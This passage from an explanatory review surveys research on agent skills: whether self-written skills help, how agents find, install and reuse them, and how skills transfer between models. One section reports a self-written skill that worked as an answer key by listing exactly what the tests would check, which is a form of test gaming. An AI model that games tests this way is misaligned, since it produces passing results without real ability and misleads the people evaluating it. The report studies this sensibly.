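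Self-written skills lowered the pass rate in all three combinations of model and software tested. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code fell 8.1 points, from 43.0% to 34.9%, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI fell 11.3 points, from 46.8% to 35.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI fell 11.5 points, from 36.0% to 24.5%. Curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same tasks. Between three and eight of the 261 attempts in each combination have no score, but even if they had all passed, the losses would still be about 7 to 10 points.

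Li and colleagues then read a small number of trajectories, chosen because the results differed sharply between conditions, and found four things going on.

The solver often never opened the skills. In 10 of 12 audited trajectories from Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, it didn't list, read or mention them. Agents generally have trouble using skills. *Skill-Use* (2026), a benchmark of 79 real skills and 177 tasks, scores agents on whether they open the relevant skill, follow its procedure and avoid forbidden operations. The best of the eight models tested scored only 0.613.

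In Claude Code, the creator and the solver shared one sandbox within each attempt, and writing the skill sometimes used up the time for the task. In one task, which involved converting a 3D model, the creator produced a correct file while investigating. In keeping with its instructions not to solve the task, it saved the file in a temporary folder, and it was still writing the skill when the attempt ended.

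When solvers did read a self-written skill, they could inherit its mistakes. One creator wrote, as a "critical gotcha", that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and added a script to convert them. The solver ran the script without question in both attempts and got a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill for the same task included a warning against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test ten days after these runs to also accept millimetres, so the failure was partly the test's fault.

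The clearest success came from a skill that was in effect an answer key. On a task about repairing a web page, the creator inspected the page and listed the exact components that the tests would check. The solver passed every time with this skill, while agents with the curated skill failed every time. But the list would be no use for any other page.

These causes don't fully explain the losses. The unopened skills in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI explain the lack of a gain but not a drop of 11 points, because a skill can't mislead an agent that never opens it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't isolate the quality of the skills, since it also reflects the solver's failure to find them and interference between the two sessions.

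Their first version of the experiment, from February 2026, avoided some of this. The agent wrote down the knowledge it thought it would need and then solved the task in the same session, so there was no separate skill to overlook. Across five models and 84 tasks, the average loss was 1.3 points. GPT-5.2 lost 5.6 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.4, and Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2.1. The models and some of the tasks have changed since, so the two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that the two-session design caused much of the later loss. In the February version, self-written skills made little difference on average, whereas curated skills added 16.2 points. Many of the self-written procedures were too vague to help, such as advice to "use pandas for data processing" (pandas is a Python library) with no mention of which functions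 to call.

### Studies in which self-written skills helped

*SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) tried to repair the same weak self-written skills. Its system runs an agent on a task with and without the skill and has a language model compare the two outputs. It then checks whether the skill improved the result, whether its description would lead an agent to open it for the right tasks, whether the agent followed its instructions, and whether the skill covers the various ways of doing the task. The model turns these findings into a list of improvements and rewrites the skill. It has no access to the correct answers or the benchmark's tests.

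SkillAxe distinguishes bad instructions from good instructions that the agent ignored. Suppose a spreadsheet has the wrong shade of yellow. If the skill specified the exact colour code, the agent is at fault and SkillAxe leaves the instruction unchanged. If the skill specified only "yellow", SkillAxe adds the code.

Gautam and colleagues tested one round of revision on 77 SkillsBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, running each task twice. They scored the results in three ways:

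| Score | No skill | Self-written | Revised by SkillAxe | Written by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate, benchmark's tests | 26.7% | 32.5% | 41.6% | 51.9% |
| Pass rate, language model as judge | 42.7% | 39.0% | 54.5% | 62.3% |
| Mean reward, benchmark's tests | 24.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% | 46.0% |

By the first score, one revision closed almost half the gap between self-written and human-written skills. The third score uses the same tests but averages partial credit instead of converting it to pass or fail. By that score, the revision added only 1.5 points, with a margin of error of more than 8 points either way. So SkillAxe may have helped a lot or hardly at all, depending on how one counts partly correct work.

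The revised skills helped, if at all, mainly by keeping the agent from crashing or stalling. With them, the agent produced output that could be graded on 72.7% of tasks, up from 46.7% with no skill. The pass rate among those outputs was 57.1% with or without the skills. In one task, the agent had to fill in placeholders in a Word template. Word often stores a placeholder such as `{{POSITION}}` in two pieces, so a search for the whole placeholder finds nothing. The revised skill described this problem and how to join the pieces first.

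Alzubi and colleagues tested EvoSkill, the system that learns from wrong answers, on SealQA as well as the Treasury questions. SealQA is a set of 111 questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful results. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 26.6% correctly without the new skills and 38.7% with them. One of the skills, for persistent searching, included an instruction to consider other interpretations of the question's terms before settling on an answer. Unlike the creators in SkillsBench, EvoSkill had the correct answers to its training questions.

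### Does it help to attempt the task first?

Agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills before anyone had attempted the task, while EvoSkill and SkillAxe revised theirs after seeing attempts. This could explain the conflicting results. In the electricity example, an agent that has never added up the meter files has no reason to write that Leeds reports in megawatt-hours. It would more likely write a reminder to check the units, which a capable model already knows to do.

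Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) give strong evidence in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* that models need some outside information to improve a skill. They had six models find and fix problems in expert-written skills, 30 times in a row, without running any task. The models were newer than those in SkillsBench and included GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, both from autumn 2026. Each model then attempted the SkillsBench tasks with its rewritten skills. The average pass rate had fallen by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. By the end, all six models' pass rates had fallen, by 10.3 to 23.0 points. On a set of logic questions, thirty rewrites removed the whole benefit of the skill, and on a set of medical calculations the models did slightly worse with the rewritten skill than with none.

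To find out what the rewrites had removed, Guo, Chen and colleagues had each model write ten skills of its own from a one-sentence description of the topic. They then split each expert skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code, and counted how many of the model's ten skills contained each item. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten had survived, compared with 23.1% of the items that appeared in none, so the models had lost most of what only the expert had supplied. A model that rewrote the electricity skill this way would probably keep "check the totals" and drop the line about Leeds.

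Guo, Chen and colleagues put different groups of the lost items back into the final versions. Restoring the items that no self-written skill had contained recovered 8.8 points on SkillsBench, compared with 4.4 for the other lost items. This also suggests why self-written skills add so little. If a model writes only what it would have done anyway, it learns nothing new from reading the skill. In a further test, the researchers left the expert's text unchanged but marked the items that the model would not have written itself and added a note asking the agent to follow them closely. This raised the pass rate by 4.8 points on average.

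*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) classified the ways in which skills affected agents' work. In 65.7% of cases, the skill kept the agent to a steady course of action, which the paper calls procedural anchoring. Only 4.5% involved supplying a missing fact. These results can be true even if skills are valuable for an expert's unusual content, because that content is often a procedure, such as which statistical method to use for floods.

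Attempting the task first is not the whole explanation, though, because in SkillAxe's second experiment, skills written without any attempts helped as much as revised ones. Gautam and colleagues built two skill libraries for an Excel agent from 200 spreadsheet tasks. A model wrote the 69 skills in the first library from the task descriptions alone, without running the agent. SkillAxe produced the 22 skills in the second library and revised them, partly by using the agent's attempts. On 50 new tasks, the agent passed 16% with no skills and 52% with either library.

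That result is hard to interpret. The agent opened a skill from the unrevised library for only 20% of requests. If the rate was the same on these 50 tasks, it opened one on about 10 of them, yet 18 tasks went from failure to success. In that case, part of the gain must have come from something other than the instructions in the skills, perhaps the list of skill names and descriptions in the prompt. The 50 tasks also may not be typical of the rest, because they were the ones that the agent had completed under all three conditions.

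Some agents do learn from attempts but gain little or nothing. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gradually added tools, skills and specialist agents to the harness while agents learned from practice tasks. The benefit of learning varied widely between stages and environments, and what an agent learned with a small harness didn't reliably help it with a larger one. In the SKILL-DISCO experiments, too, skills from single successful attempts did serious harm, while skills that captured what many attempts had in common helped slightly.

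An agent can learn something new by attempting a task, but it also needs a way to tell what went wrong, and it has to separate the general lesson from the details of that task. SkillsBench and EvoSkill differ in when the agents write skills, but also in their models, tasks and access to correct answers, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes.

### Do agents reuse their skills on later tasks?

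A skill library is worth building only if its skills help with new tasks. Higher scores alone don't show that the skills help, because a system that writes skills usually also makes more attempts and checks its work more often. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) looked for reuse in two systems for mathematics and found almost none.

One of them, LEGO-Prover, wrote formal proofs and stored useful intermediate results, called lemmas, for later proofs. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 reached the prompt for a successful proof, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. The total rises to six if it includes lemmas that the model altered but whose names recurred. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then gave each problem its own library, so that nothing could pass between problems. On a sample of 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer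 than the original.

The other system, TroVE, wrote Python functions for solving word problems. Its libraries ended up with 15 functions, and in 3,201 test questions it reused a function in a correct solution three times. Twice the function checked for prime numbers, and once it checked for perfect squares. TroVE generated 15 solutions to each question and chose among them by majority vote. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues kept the 15 solutions per question but disabled the library, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

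They concluded that the systems' gains came mainly from correcting failed attempts and from voting. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, a follow-up on LEGO-Prover, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) called for researchers to give the comparison system the same computing budget and to examine what agents do with their libraries. The 2024 experiments used small models by current standards (GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama 7B), and the mathematics questions may have had too little in common for any library to help. The experiments show that a growing library and a rising score are not enough to establish that agents reuse skills, but they don't show that agents can't.

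### Skills for whole tasks and for parts of tasks

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of self-written skill carry over to later tasks. It compared skills that summarise a whole task with skills that cover one subtask. In the electricity example, a whole-task skill would describe how to prepare the October report, while a subtask skill might describe how to compare each site's total with the month before. An agent that had to check water bills could use the subtask skill but little of the whole-task skill. The paper also compared skills written as plain-text notes with skills written as Python functions.

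Each agent worked through a series of tasks, wrote a skill after each task or subtask, and automatically received the five skills whose descriptions best matched what it was doing next. The tasks came from three benchmarks: AppWorld (417 tasks using simulated phone and web apps), OfficeBench (300 office tasks) and KramaBench (92 data analysis tasks). Feng and colleagues ran 11 models, from small open-weight ones to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average success rates were:

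| | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent that works on the whole task at once | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Agent that divides the task into subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Whole-task skills lowered scores by 1.2 points as text and 4.1 as code. Subtask skills raised them by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 as code. Dividing the task into subtasks helps even without skills, so each row has its own baseline. To check that the skills made the difference, and not the division into subtasks, Feng and colleagues gave the subtask skills to the whole-task agent. It did better with them than with its own skills on all three benchmarks.

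The average gains are small relative to the margin of error of about 2 points, and results vary widely between models. On AppWorld, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 27.3% of tasks without skills and 1.0% with whole-task code skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, fell from 68.1% to 52.3% with whole-task code skills but rose from 68.3% to 77.5% with subtask code skills. It reached only 72.4% with text skills, so the general advantage of text over code did not hold for this model on this benchmark.

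Feng and colleagues explain the pattern by a trade-off. A useful skill has to match some real task closely, but it also has to be relevant to many tasks. They measure both with embeddings, which Voyager also used to match skills to tasks. Let *cⱼ* be the similarity between a skill and task *j*, out of *N* tasks. Then

```
specificity  = probability that the largest c_j is at least
               the similarity of two randomly chosen tasks
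abstractness = exp(H) / N
utility      = specificity × abstractness
```

Here *H* is the entropy of the similarities after they are converted into shares that add up to 1, and exp(*H*) is roughly the number of tasks to which the skill is relevant. If a skill were equally relevant to 30 tasks out of 300 and irrelevant to the rest, its abstractness would be 30/300 = 0.1. In an invented example, a skill with a specificity of 0.95 and an abstractness of 0.3 has a utility of 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285. A less exact skill that applies more widely, with a specificity of 0.8 and an abstractness of 0.6, has a utility of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

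Agents succeeded more often when given higher-utility skills. The whole-task agent's success rate was 14.0% on tasks with the lowest-utility skills and 24.5% on tasks with the highest. For the subtask agent, the rates were 22.8% and 31.0%. The difference might arise because easy tasks attract better-matching skills, so Feng and colleagues also split each library in half by utility and reran the same tasks with each half separately. The high-utility half gave better results. The utility score is calculated from only the skills and a list of task descriptions, so someone could use it to remove low-utility skills from a library without running an agent.

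They also measured how often skills carried over from earlier tasks to later ones. They split each series of tasks into 50 consecutive groups, giving 1,225 pairs of an earlier and a later group, and calculated the share of pairs in which an agent in the later group received a skill from the earlier one. The share was higher for subtask skills on all three benchmarks. This standard is looser than that of Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, who counted only what appeared in a correct solution, because the system delivers five skills whether or not the agent needs them.

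EvoSkill also tested whether a skill developed on one benchmark helps on another. Alzubi and colleagues took the skill for persistent searching that EvoSkill had developed on SealQA and gave it, unchanged, to an agent working on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require web browsing. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 48.8%. The sample had 128 questions, so the gain amounts to about seven more correct answers, which could be partly luck. The skill is also very general, since it consists mostly of instructions to keep looking. A procedure tied to Treasury tables would have helped much less on BrowseComp.

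## How does an agent find and install a skill that someone else wrote?

To install someone else's skill, a person or an agent copies its folder to where the harness looks for skills. A person usually picks the skill and confirms the installation, and the agent then decides when to open it. Finding the right skill is harder than installing it. Public sites list about two million skills, many of them duplicates, and agents often fail to open relevant skills they already have. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to search a large public collection that contained no skills written for its tasks, it solved only slightly more tasks than it did without skills.

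### Where public skills come from

Some skills come with the harness. Hermes Agent, for example, copies a bundled set into its skills folder during setup. Developers also publish skills in code repositories, mostly on GitHub, and anyone who knows a repository's name can install from it. Registries index skills from many authors and let users search them. Nous Research lists several registries that work with Hermes Agent, including skills.sh, which belongs to the software company Vercel, and browse.sh, which has more than 200 skills for operating particular websites.

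An agent can also get tools from a server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A skill can contain instructions for using those tools, but copying the skill's folder does not set up the server. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) found that 16.2% of the public skills in its collection need an MCP server, 70.4% need a command-line program, and 66.0% need a password or access key. A skill may therefore not work straight after installation.

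Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 public skills in spring 2026. They got 1,773,213 from marketplaces, 234,896 from direct searches of GitHub and similar sources, and 5,891 from partner organisations. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so a skill that appears both on GitHub and in a marketplace is counted twice.

Copies with small changes inflate the count further. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for copies among 137,470 public skills. Exact matching found 20,016 redundant entries. A program that compared metadata, text and code separately also caught renamed and edited copies, bringing the total to 81,427 and leaving 56,043 distinct skills. *SkillCenter* (2026) describes 41 copies of Anthropic's PowerPoint skill, spread across 35 repositories, that exact matching misses because their metadata differs, even though their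 instructions are identical.

If the ratio that Zhu and colleagues found held for all 2,014,000 skills, roughly 820,000 would be distinct. The true figure could be lower, because a sample misses copies that lie outside it, or higher, because some edited copies contain useful changes and arguably count as separate skills.

### Installing a skill, step by step

Suppose the company in the electricity example wants its monthly report as a slide deck. With Hermes, the installation goes as follows:

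1. **Search.** The user types `hermes skills search slides`. Hermes looks in a saved index of the registries and, if it finds nothing there, queries several of them directly.
2. **Selection.** The user can inspect a result before choosing it. Hermes shows the skill's repository and, where available, its weekly installs and security audits.
3. **Download.** The user types `hermes skills install` and the skill's name. Hermes puts the files in a quarantine folder and scans them for threats, such as commands that would delete data or send it elsewhere. It blocks any skill that the scanner rates as dangerous, and the user cannot override this. The user can override milder warnings.
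4. **Confirmation.** The user confirms the installation. The desktop app shows the skill's name, its source and where it will go.
5. **Placement.** Hermes copies the folder into `~/.hermes/skills/`. It also records the source and a hash, a short code computed from the files, so that it can detect later changes.
6. **Loading.** From the next session on, the agent can open the skill whenever it judges that a task calls for it, and nobody has to approve this. If the skill needs an access key, Hermes asks the user for one at this point.
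7. **Execution.** The agent follows the instructions and runs any scripts with its usual tools. Hermes has a separate approval process for dangerous commands.

A person therefore approves the skill once, and the agent then decides when to use it. Hermes ignores skills inside a code project until the user marks the project as trusted. After that, it loads new and changed skills from the project without asking again, unless the scanner rates them as dangerous.

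An agent can also add a skill without the installer. According to Nous Research's *Working with Skills*, a folder placed in the skills directory needs no registration, so an agent that can download files and write to that directory could install a skill by itself. With the `/learn` command, the agent can turn someone else's web page into a skill and, by default, save it without the user's review.

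### Searching a large collection

Keyword search ranks skills by the words they share with a query, usually using a formula called BM25 that gives rare words more weight. If a user asked how much power each office used, keyword search could easily miss `meter-report`, because its description contains neither "power" nor "office".

Embedding search, which Voyager used on its own library, compares meanings. The system stores an embedding (a list of numbers) for each skill's description, converts the query in the same way and returns the skills whose embeddings are most similar to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

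```
similarity(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| × |s|)
```

Here *q* is the query's embedding and *s* is the skill's. The dot product *q · s* is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bars stand for each vector's length. In an invented example with only two numbers per embedding, the question about power is (0.8, 0.6), `meter-report` is (0.6, 0.8) and a skill for finding animated images is (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so similarity equals the dot product, which is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the question and `meter-report`, and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for the question and the image skill. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

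*SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared search methods on 75 tasks and about 80,000 skills. Keyword search ranked a correct skill first for 31% of the tasks, and general-purpose embedding models did so for 56% to 64%. The paper's own system reached 74%. It finds 20 candidates with embedding search, then uses a second model to compare each one with the query and reorder the list.

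These systems searched the text of the skills as well as their names and descriptions. When Zheng and colleagues hid the text, accuracy fell by 37 to 44 percentage points in the three general-purpose systems they tested. Many descriptions evidently omit what distinguishes a skill from similar ones.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, had the agent do the searching. They collected 34,198 public skills, added the curated skills from SkillsBench, and measured how many of the curated skills appeared in the top five results. Claude Opus 4.6 could write several queries, read the results and search again:

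| Search method | Curated skills in the top five |
| --- | --- |
| One embedding search, using the task description | 47.0% |
| Agent with keyword search | 26.6% |
| Agent with embedding search | 63.1% |
| Agent with both, searching names and descriptions | 63.5% |
| Agent with both, also searching the skills' text | 65.5% |

The system combines the two kinds of search by adding up 0.5/(60 + *rank*) across both lists to score each skill. A skill that ranks third in both lists scores 0.0159, slightly more than one that ranks first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0153).

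Searching the skills' text added only 2 points here, far less than in Zheng and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that the agent could read the first 100 words of each result and open the full text even when the search covered only names and descriptions. The text also counted for only 5% of the embedding score.

### Choosing among installed skills

Claude Code and Codex both let the model choose among installed skills through progressive disclosure, as *The Router Within* (2026) notes. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested how well this works as the number of installed skills grows. They gave three open-weight models 82 SkillsBench tasks with the relevant skills installed, then added irrelevant skills.

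The agents opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when there were no irrelevant ones. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, they opened 27.4%, and in about half of the attempts they opened no skills. The share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts fell from 51.6% to 38.6%. When the same models only had to choose skills from the full list, without doing the task, they picked 73.9% of the relevant ones, so they could recognise the right skills but often didn't open them during a task.

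Agents missed relevant skills more because of the text in the irrelevant entries than because of the list's length. When Liu, Chen and Zhang replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless text of about the same length in a test on ten tasks, the share of relevant skills that agents opened rose from 18.6% to 63.9%. Telling the agent to consider its skills before starting helped less, raising the share to 44.6%.

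A more effective remedy is a separate step in which a model picks up to five skills and the agent sees only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, this brought the share of tasks solved back to 51.6% and cut the tokens used per attempt from about 2 million to 550,000. For 10,000 skills, Liu, Chen and Zhang used embedding search to shorten the list before the model chose. But the agent can't see a skill that this step wrongly leaves out.

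Li and colleagues concluded that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck, but their agents had only a few task-specific skills to choose from. The two results are compatible if finding skills is hard mainly when the library is large.

Poor descriptions make the choice harder. In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked 138,133 public SKILL.md files and found that 52.3% didn't specify when to use the skill. In a keyword search test, skills with sound descriptions ranked first for 88.5% of queries, compared with 82.6% for skills with defective ones. The gap might be different when a model chooses the skill.

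### From hand-picked skills to open search

Liu, Ji and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of skills survives when agents have to find them. They used 84 SkillsBench tasks and made the conditions more realistic in stages. Each model attempted each task three times per stage, with these pass rates:

| Stage | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curated skills, with an instruction to open them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
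| Curated skills, agent decides what to open | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% | – | 33.7% |
| Agent searches a collection that includes the curated skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Agent searches a collection without the curated skills | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

The dash marks a result that the paper gives only in a chart. In the stages with distractors or searching, the agent had about five skills to choose from.

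Claude gained 15.8 points from the curated skills when it could decide which to open, but only 3.0 points when it had to search a collection that didn't include them. The gain shrank partly because Claude left skills unopened. It opened all the curated skills in 49% of attempts when they were the only ones available, and in 31% when there were also distractors. In the last search stage, it opened any skill in only 16% of attempts.

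Opening more skills isn't enough, though. Kimi opened at least one curated skill in 86% of attempts, compared with 62% for Claude, but telling it to open them all did not improve its results. The decline was also not perfectly steady, as Qwen's pass rate rose slightly when Liu, Ji and colleagues added distractors.

In the last search stage, Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse than with no skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues suggest that irrelevant skills mislead weaker models. However, each pass rate is based on 252 attempts, so the drops of about five attempts for Kimi and two for Qwen could easily be due to chance. Claude's gain of 3.0 points equals only about eight attempts.

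The curated skills also fit their tasks unusually well. The skills for one task about flooding included the data service to call, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting flood days. A user who searches a public registry will rarely find such a close match, so the early stages are closer to a best case than to normal use.

### Adapting a skill to the task

Liu, Ji and colleagues then tested whether an agent could make better use of the skills it found by rewriting them. The agent read the task and the retrieved skills, tried to solve the task, and judged its own result without access to the benchmark's tests. It then wrote new skills that kept what had worked, corrected what had not and added what was missing, and an agent attempted the task with them. The test also included Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks with no curated skills.

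| Tasks and collection | Model | No skills | Retrieved skills | Adapted skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillsBench, curated skills included | Claude | 35.4% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| | Kimi | 21.8% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| | Qwen | 20.5% | 26.7% | 30.8% |
| SkillsBench, curated skills removed | Claude | 35.4% | 38.4% | 37.9% |
| | Kimi | 21.8% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| | Qwen | 20.5% | 19.7% | 21.5% |
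| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude | 57.7% | 61.4% | 65.5% |
| | Kimi | 46.6% | 50.6% | 56.2% |
| | Qwen | 44.7% | 44.2% | 49.1% |

Claude had scored 11.1 points lower when it searched a collection containing the curated skills than when it received them directly. Adapting the retrieved skills recovered 8.1 of these points, or 73%. Qwen recovered 4.1 of the 4.9 points it had lost, but Kimi lost another 6.8, perhaps because it misjudged which skills had been useful.

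Adaptation helped little on SkillsBench without the curated skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well the retrieved skills covered each task on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.3 to 3.5 without the curated skills and 3.8 to 4.1 in the other two conditions. They conclude that adaptation makes useful material more effective but cannot supply what is missing. In one Terminal-Bench task, for instance, the agent found two skills that each covered part of the problem and succeeded after merging them.

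Some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempt, because an agent that adapts its skills has already tried the task once. The comparison did not include an agent that made a first attempt and took notes without retrieved skills. Liu, Ji and colleagues also tried rewriting each skill without showing the agent the task, which a registry could do once for all its users. The rewriting raised Claude's pass rate by about 2 points on Terminal-Bench and on SkillsBench with the curated skills included, but lowered it by 1 point on SkillsBench without them.

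### What a public skill adds when it fits the task

Shaposhnikov and colleagues asked what a public skill adds when the agent has the right one. They took about 500 skills from well-known organisations and had agents write about 1,000 tasks based on them. Nineteen models attempted each task with and without the skill, and the agents with a skill knew that it was relevant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the results on two 100-point scales, one for completing the task and one for following the skill's instructions. Some of the average scores, without and with skills, were:

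| Model | Task completion | Following instructions | Gain in overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 → 97.5 | 59.8 → 88.0 | 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.8 → 97.0 | 49.0 → 85.9 | 22.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 → 96.5 | 56.5 → 79.9 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 → 92.0 | 48.7 → 60.1 | 7.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 45.7 → 50.0 | 18.6 → 25.2 | 5.5 |

Most models could already do the tasks, and the skills mainly changed how they did them. For example, one skill tells agents to use `hf`, the current command for the model-sharing site Hugging Face, instead of the outdated `huggingface-cli`. Without the skill, the agent kept using the old command.

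Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the gains in following instructions come partly from the test's design, because an agent without the skill has to guess the skill author's preferences. The smaller gains in task completion are better evidence of added ability, although many models were already close to the maximum. The researchers work for Tessl, whose registry supplied the skills. They selected popular skills that had passed a security check, so the results are not typical of the two million public skills.

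The benefit varied by field. Instruction-following scores rose by 38.1 points for media and file processing, where skills often prescribe exact steps and formats, but by only 16.7 points for software testing and code quality, where skills tend to give general principles. Shaposhnikov and colleagues suggest that skill writers test their own skills with the same comparison and remove any that make no difference.

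## Does a skill written by one model work for another?

A skill written by one model usually helps another, though often less than a skill developed for the model that uses it. In the most complete comparison, models got about 72% as much benefit from libraries developed on another model as from their own. Almost all the test tasks closely resembled the tasks the skills came from, so there is better evidence that skills carry over to new models than to new kinds of work.

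### The frozen-library test

To test whether skills transfer between models, researchers have one model, the author, write a skill library. They then freeze the files and give them to a different model, the user model, for a set of test tasks.

The result needs two baselines. The user model's pass rate without skills shows whether the library helps at all. Its pass rate with a library made for it by the same method shows how much of the benefit is lost in the transfer. Let *P(u, L)* be the pass rate of user model *u* with library *L*, and let *Lₐ* and *Lᵤ* be the libraries made for the author and for the user model. Then

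```
gain           = P(u, L_a) − P(u, no skills)
loss           = P(u, L_u) − P(u, L_a)
share retained = gain / (P(u, L_u) − P(u, no skills))
```

For example, the small model Qwen3.5-4B completed 32.1% of the ALFWorld household tasks without skills, 82.1% with a library developed on a larger model, and 88.1% with a library developed on itself. The larger model's library raised its score by 50.0 points, a loss of 6.0 points compared with its own library, so it retained 89% of the benefit (50.0/56.0). Most studies include only the baseline without skills, which is enough to calculate the gain but not the loss.

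### How much of the benefit is lost?

The example comes from *EvoMoSkill* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which used both baselines. The study developed a separate skill library for each of three models, then tested every library on every model. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote all three libraries. For each one, it studied the target model's failed attempts, drafted changes, and kept those that helped that model in repeated trials. The libraries therefore share a writer but were shaped by different models' mistakes.

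The tests covered 134 ALFWorld tasks, 1,400 questions from SearchQA, which supplies search results to answer from, and 280 tasks from SpreadsheetBench, which involves editing real workbooks:

| Benchmark | User model | No skills | Own library | Libraries developed on other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 86.6% | 76.9% (Qwen3.5-4B), 80.6% (Opus 4.6) |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 32.1% | 88.1% | 82.1% (Qwen3-32B), 64.9% (Opus 4.6) |
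| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.6% | 95.5% | 87.3% (Qwen3-32B), 91.0% (Qwen3.5-4B) |
| SearchQA | Qwen3-32B | 72.3% | 81.0% | 78.1% (Qwen3.5-4B), 75.1% (Opus 4.6) |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 68.2% | 81.1% | 77.4% (Qwen3-32B), 72.4% (Opus 4.6) |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 88.1% | 86.9% (Qwen3-32B), 87.4% (Qwen3.5-4B) |
| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen3-32B | 22.5% | 42.9% | 36.4% (Qwen3.5-4B), 39.3% (Opus 4.6) |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 9.6% | 28.9% | 27.5% (Qwen3-32B), 23.6% (Opus 4.6) |
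| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8% | 80.7% | 74.3% (Qwen3-32B), 69.3% (Qwen3.5-4B) |

In all 18 transfers, the model scored higher with another model's skill library than with no skills, by 2.9 to 50.0 points, but lower than with its own library. The average gain was 16.7 points with a transferred library and 23.1 points with the model's own, so transferred libraries kept 72% of the average gain. The shortfall compared with the model's own library ranged from 0.8 points, for Opus on SearchQA, to 23.1 points, for Qwen3.5-4B using Opus's library on ALFWorld.

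Some of these differences are small. The loss of 0.8 points, for example, is 11 questions out of 1,400 and could be due to chance. The 18 comparisons also share nine own-library scores, so they aren't independent. Still, chance alone would be unlikely to put the user model's own library first in all nine rows.

The loss probably arises because a library developed this way mixes facts that are useful to any model with reminders that are useful only to some. In the electricity example, the line about Leeds reporting in megawatt-hours would help any model, since no model could know it in advance. A reminder to open `clock-changes.md` in October would help only a model that tends to skip that step. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote its changes in response to one model's failures, so each library probably includes reminders that other models don't need and lacks some that they do need.

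Skills tested on one model and used by another still did better than skills that were never tested. Feng, Tang and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Sol write one skill per benchmark from the task description and worked examples, without revising it. Every transferred library scored higher than that skill, by 3.0 to 51.5 points.

### Do weaker models gain more?

Guo and colleagues gave the libraries that GPT-4o had produced with SKILL-DISCO, which turns patterns shared by many successful attempts into Python functions, to five other models without changing them. They report the gains as relative increases, which can look dramatic. For Qwen3.5-4B on the WebArena website tasks, the increase of 85.3% is a rise from 10.1% to 18.7%, or 8.6 points. The table gives the gains in points and as normalized gains, the share of the room for improvement:

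| User model | ALFWorld | Points | Normalized gain | WebArena | Points | Normalized gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2% → 91.0% | 29.8 | 77% | 10.1% → 18.7% | 8.6 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% → 98.5% | 44.0 | 97% | 21.2% → 23.9% | 2.7 | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% → 94.8% | 23.2 | 82% | 18.0% → 18.0% | 0.0 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8% → 98.5% | 6.7 | 82% | 32.5% → 33.7% | 1.2 | 2% |
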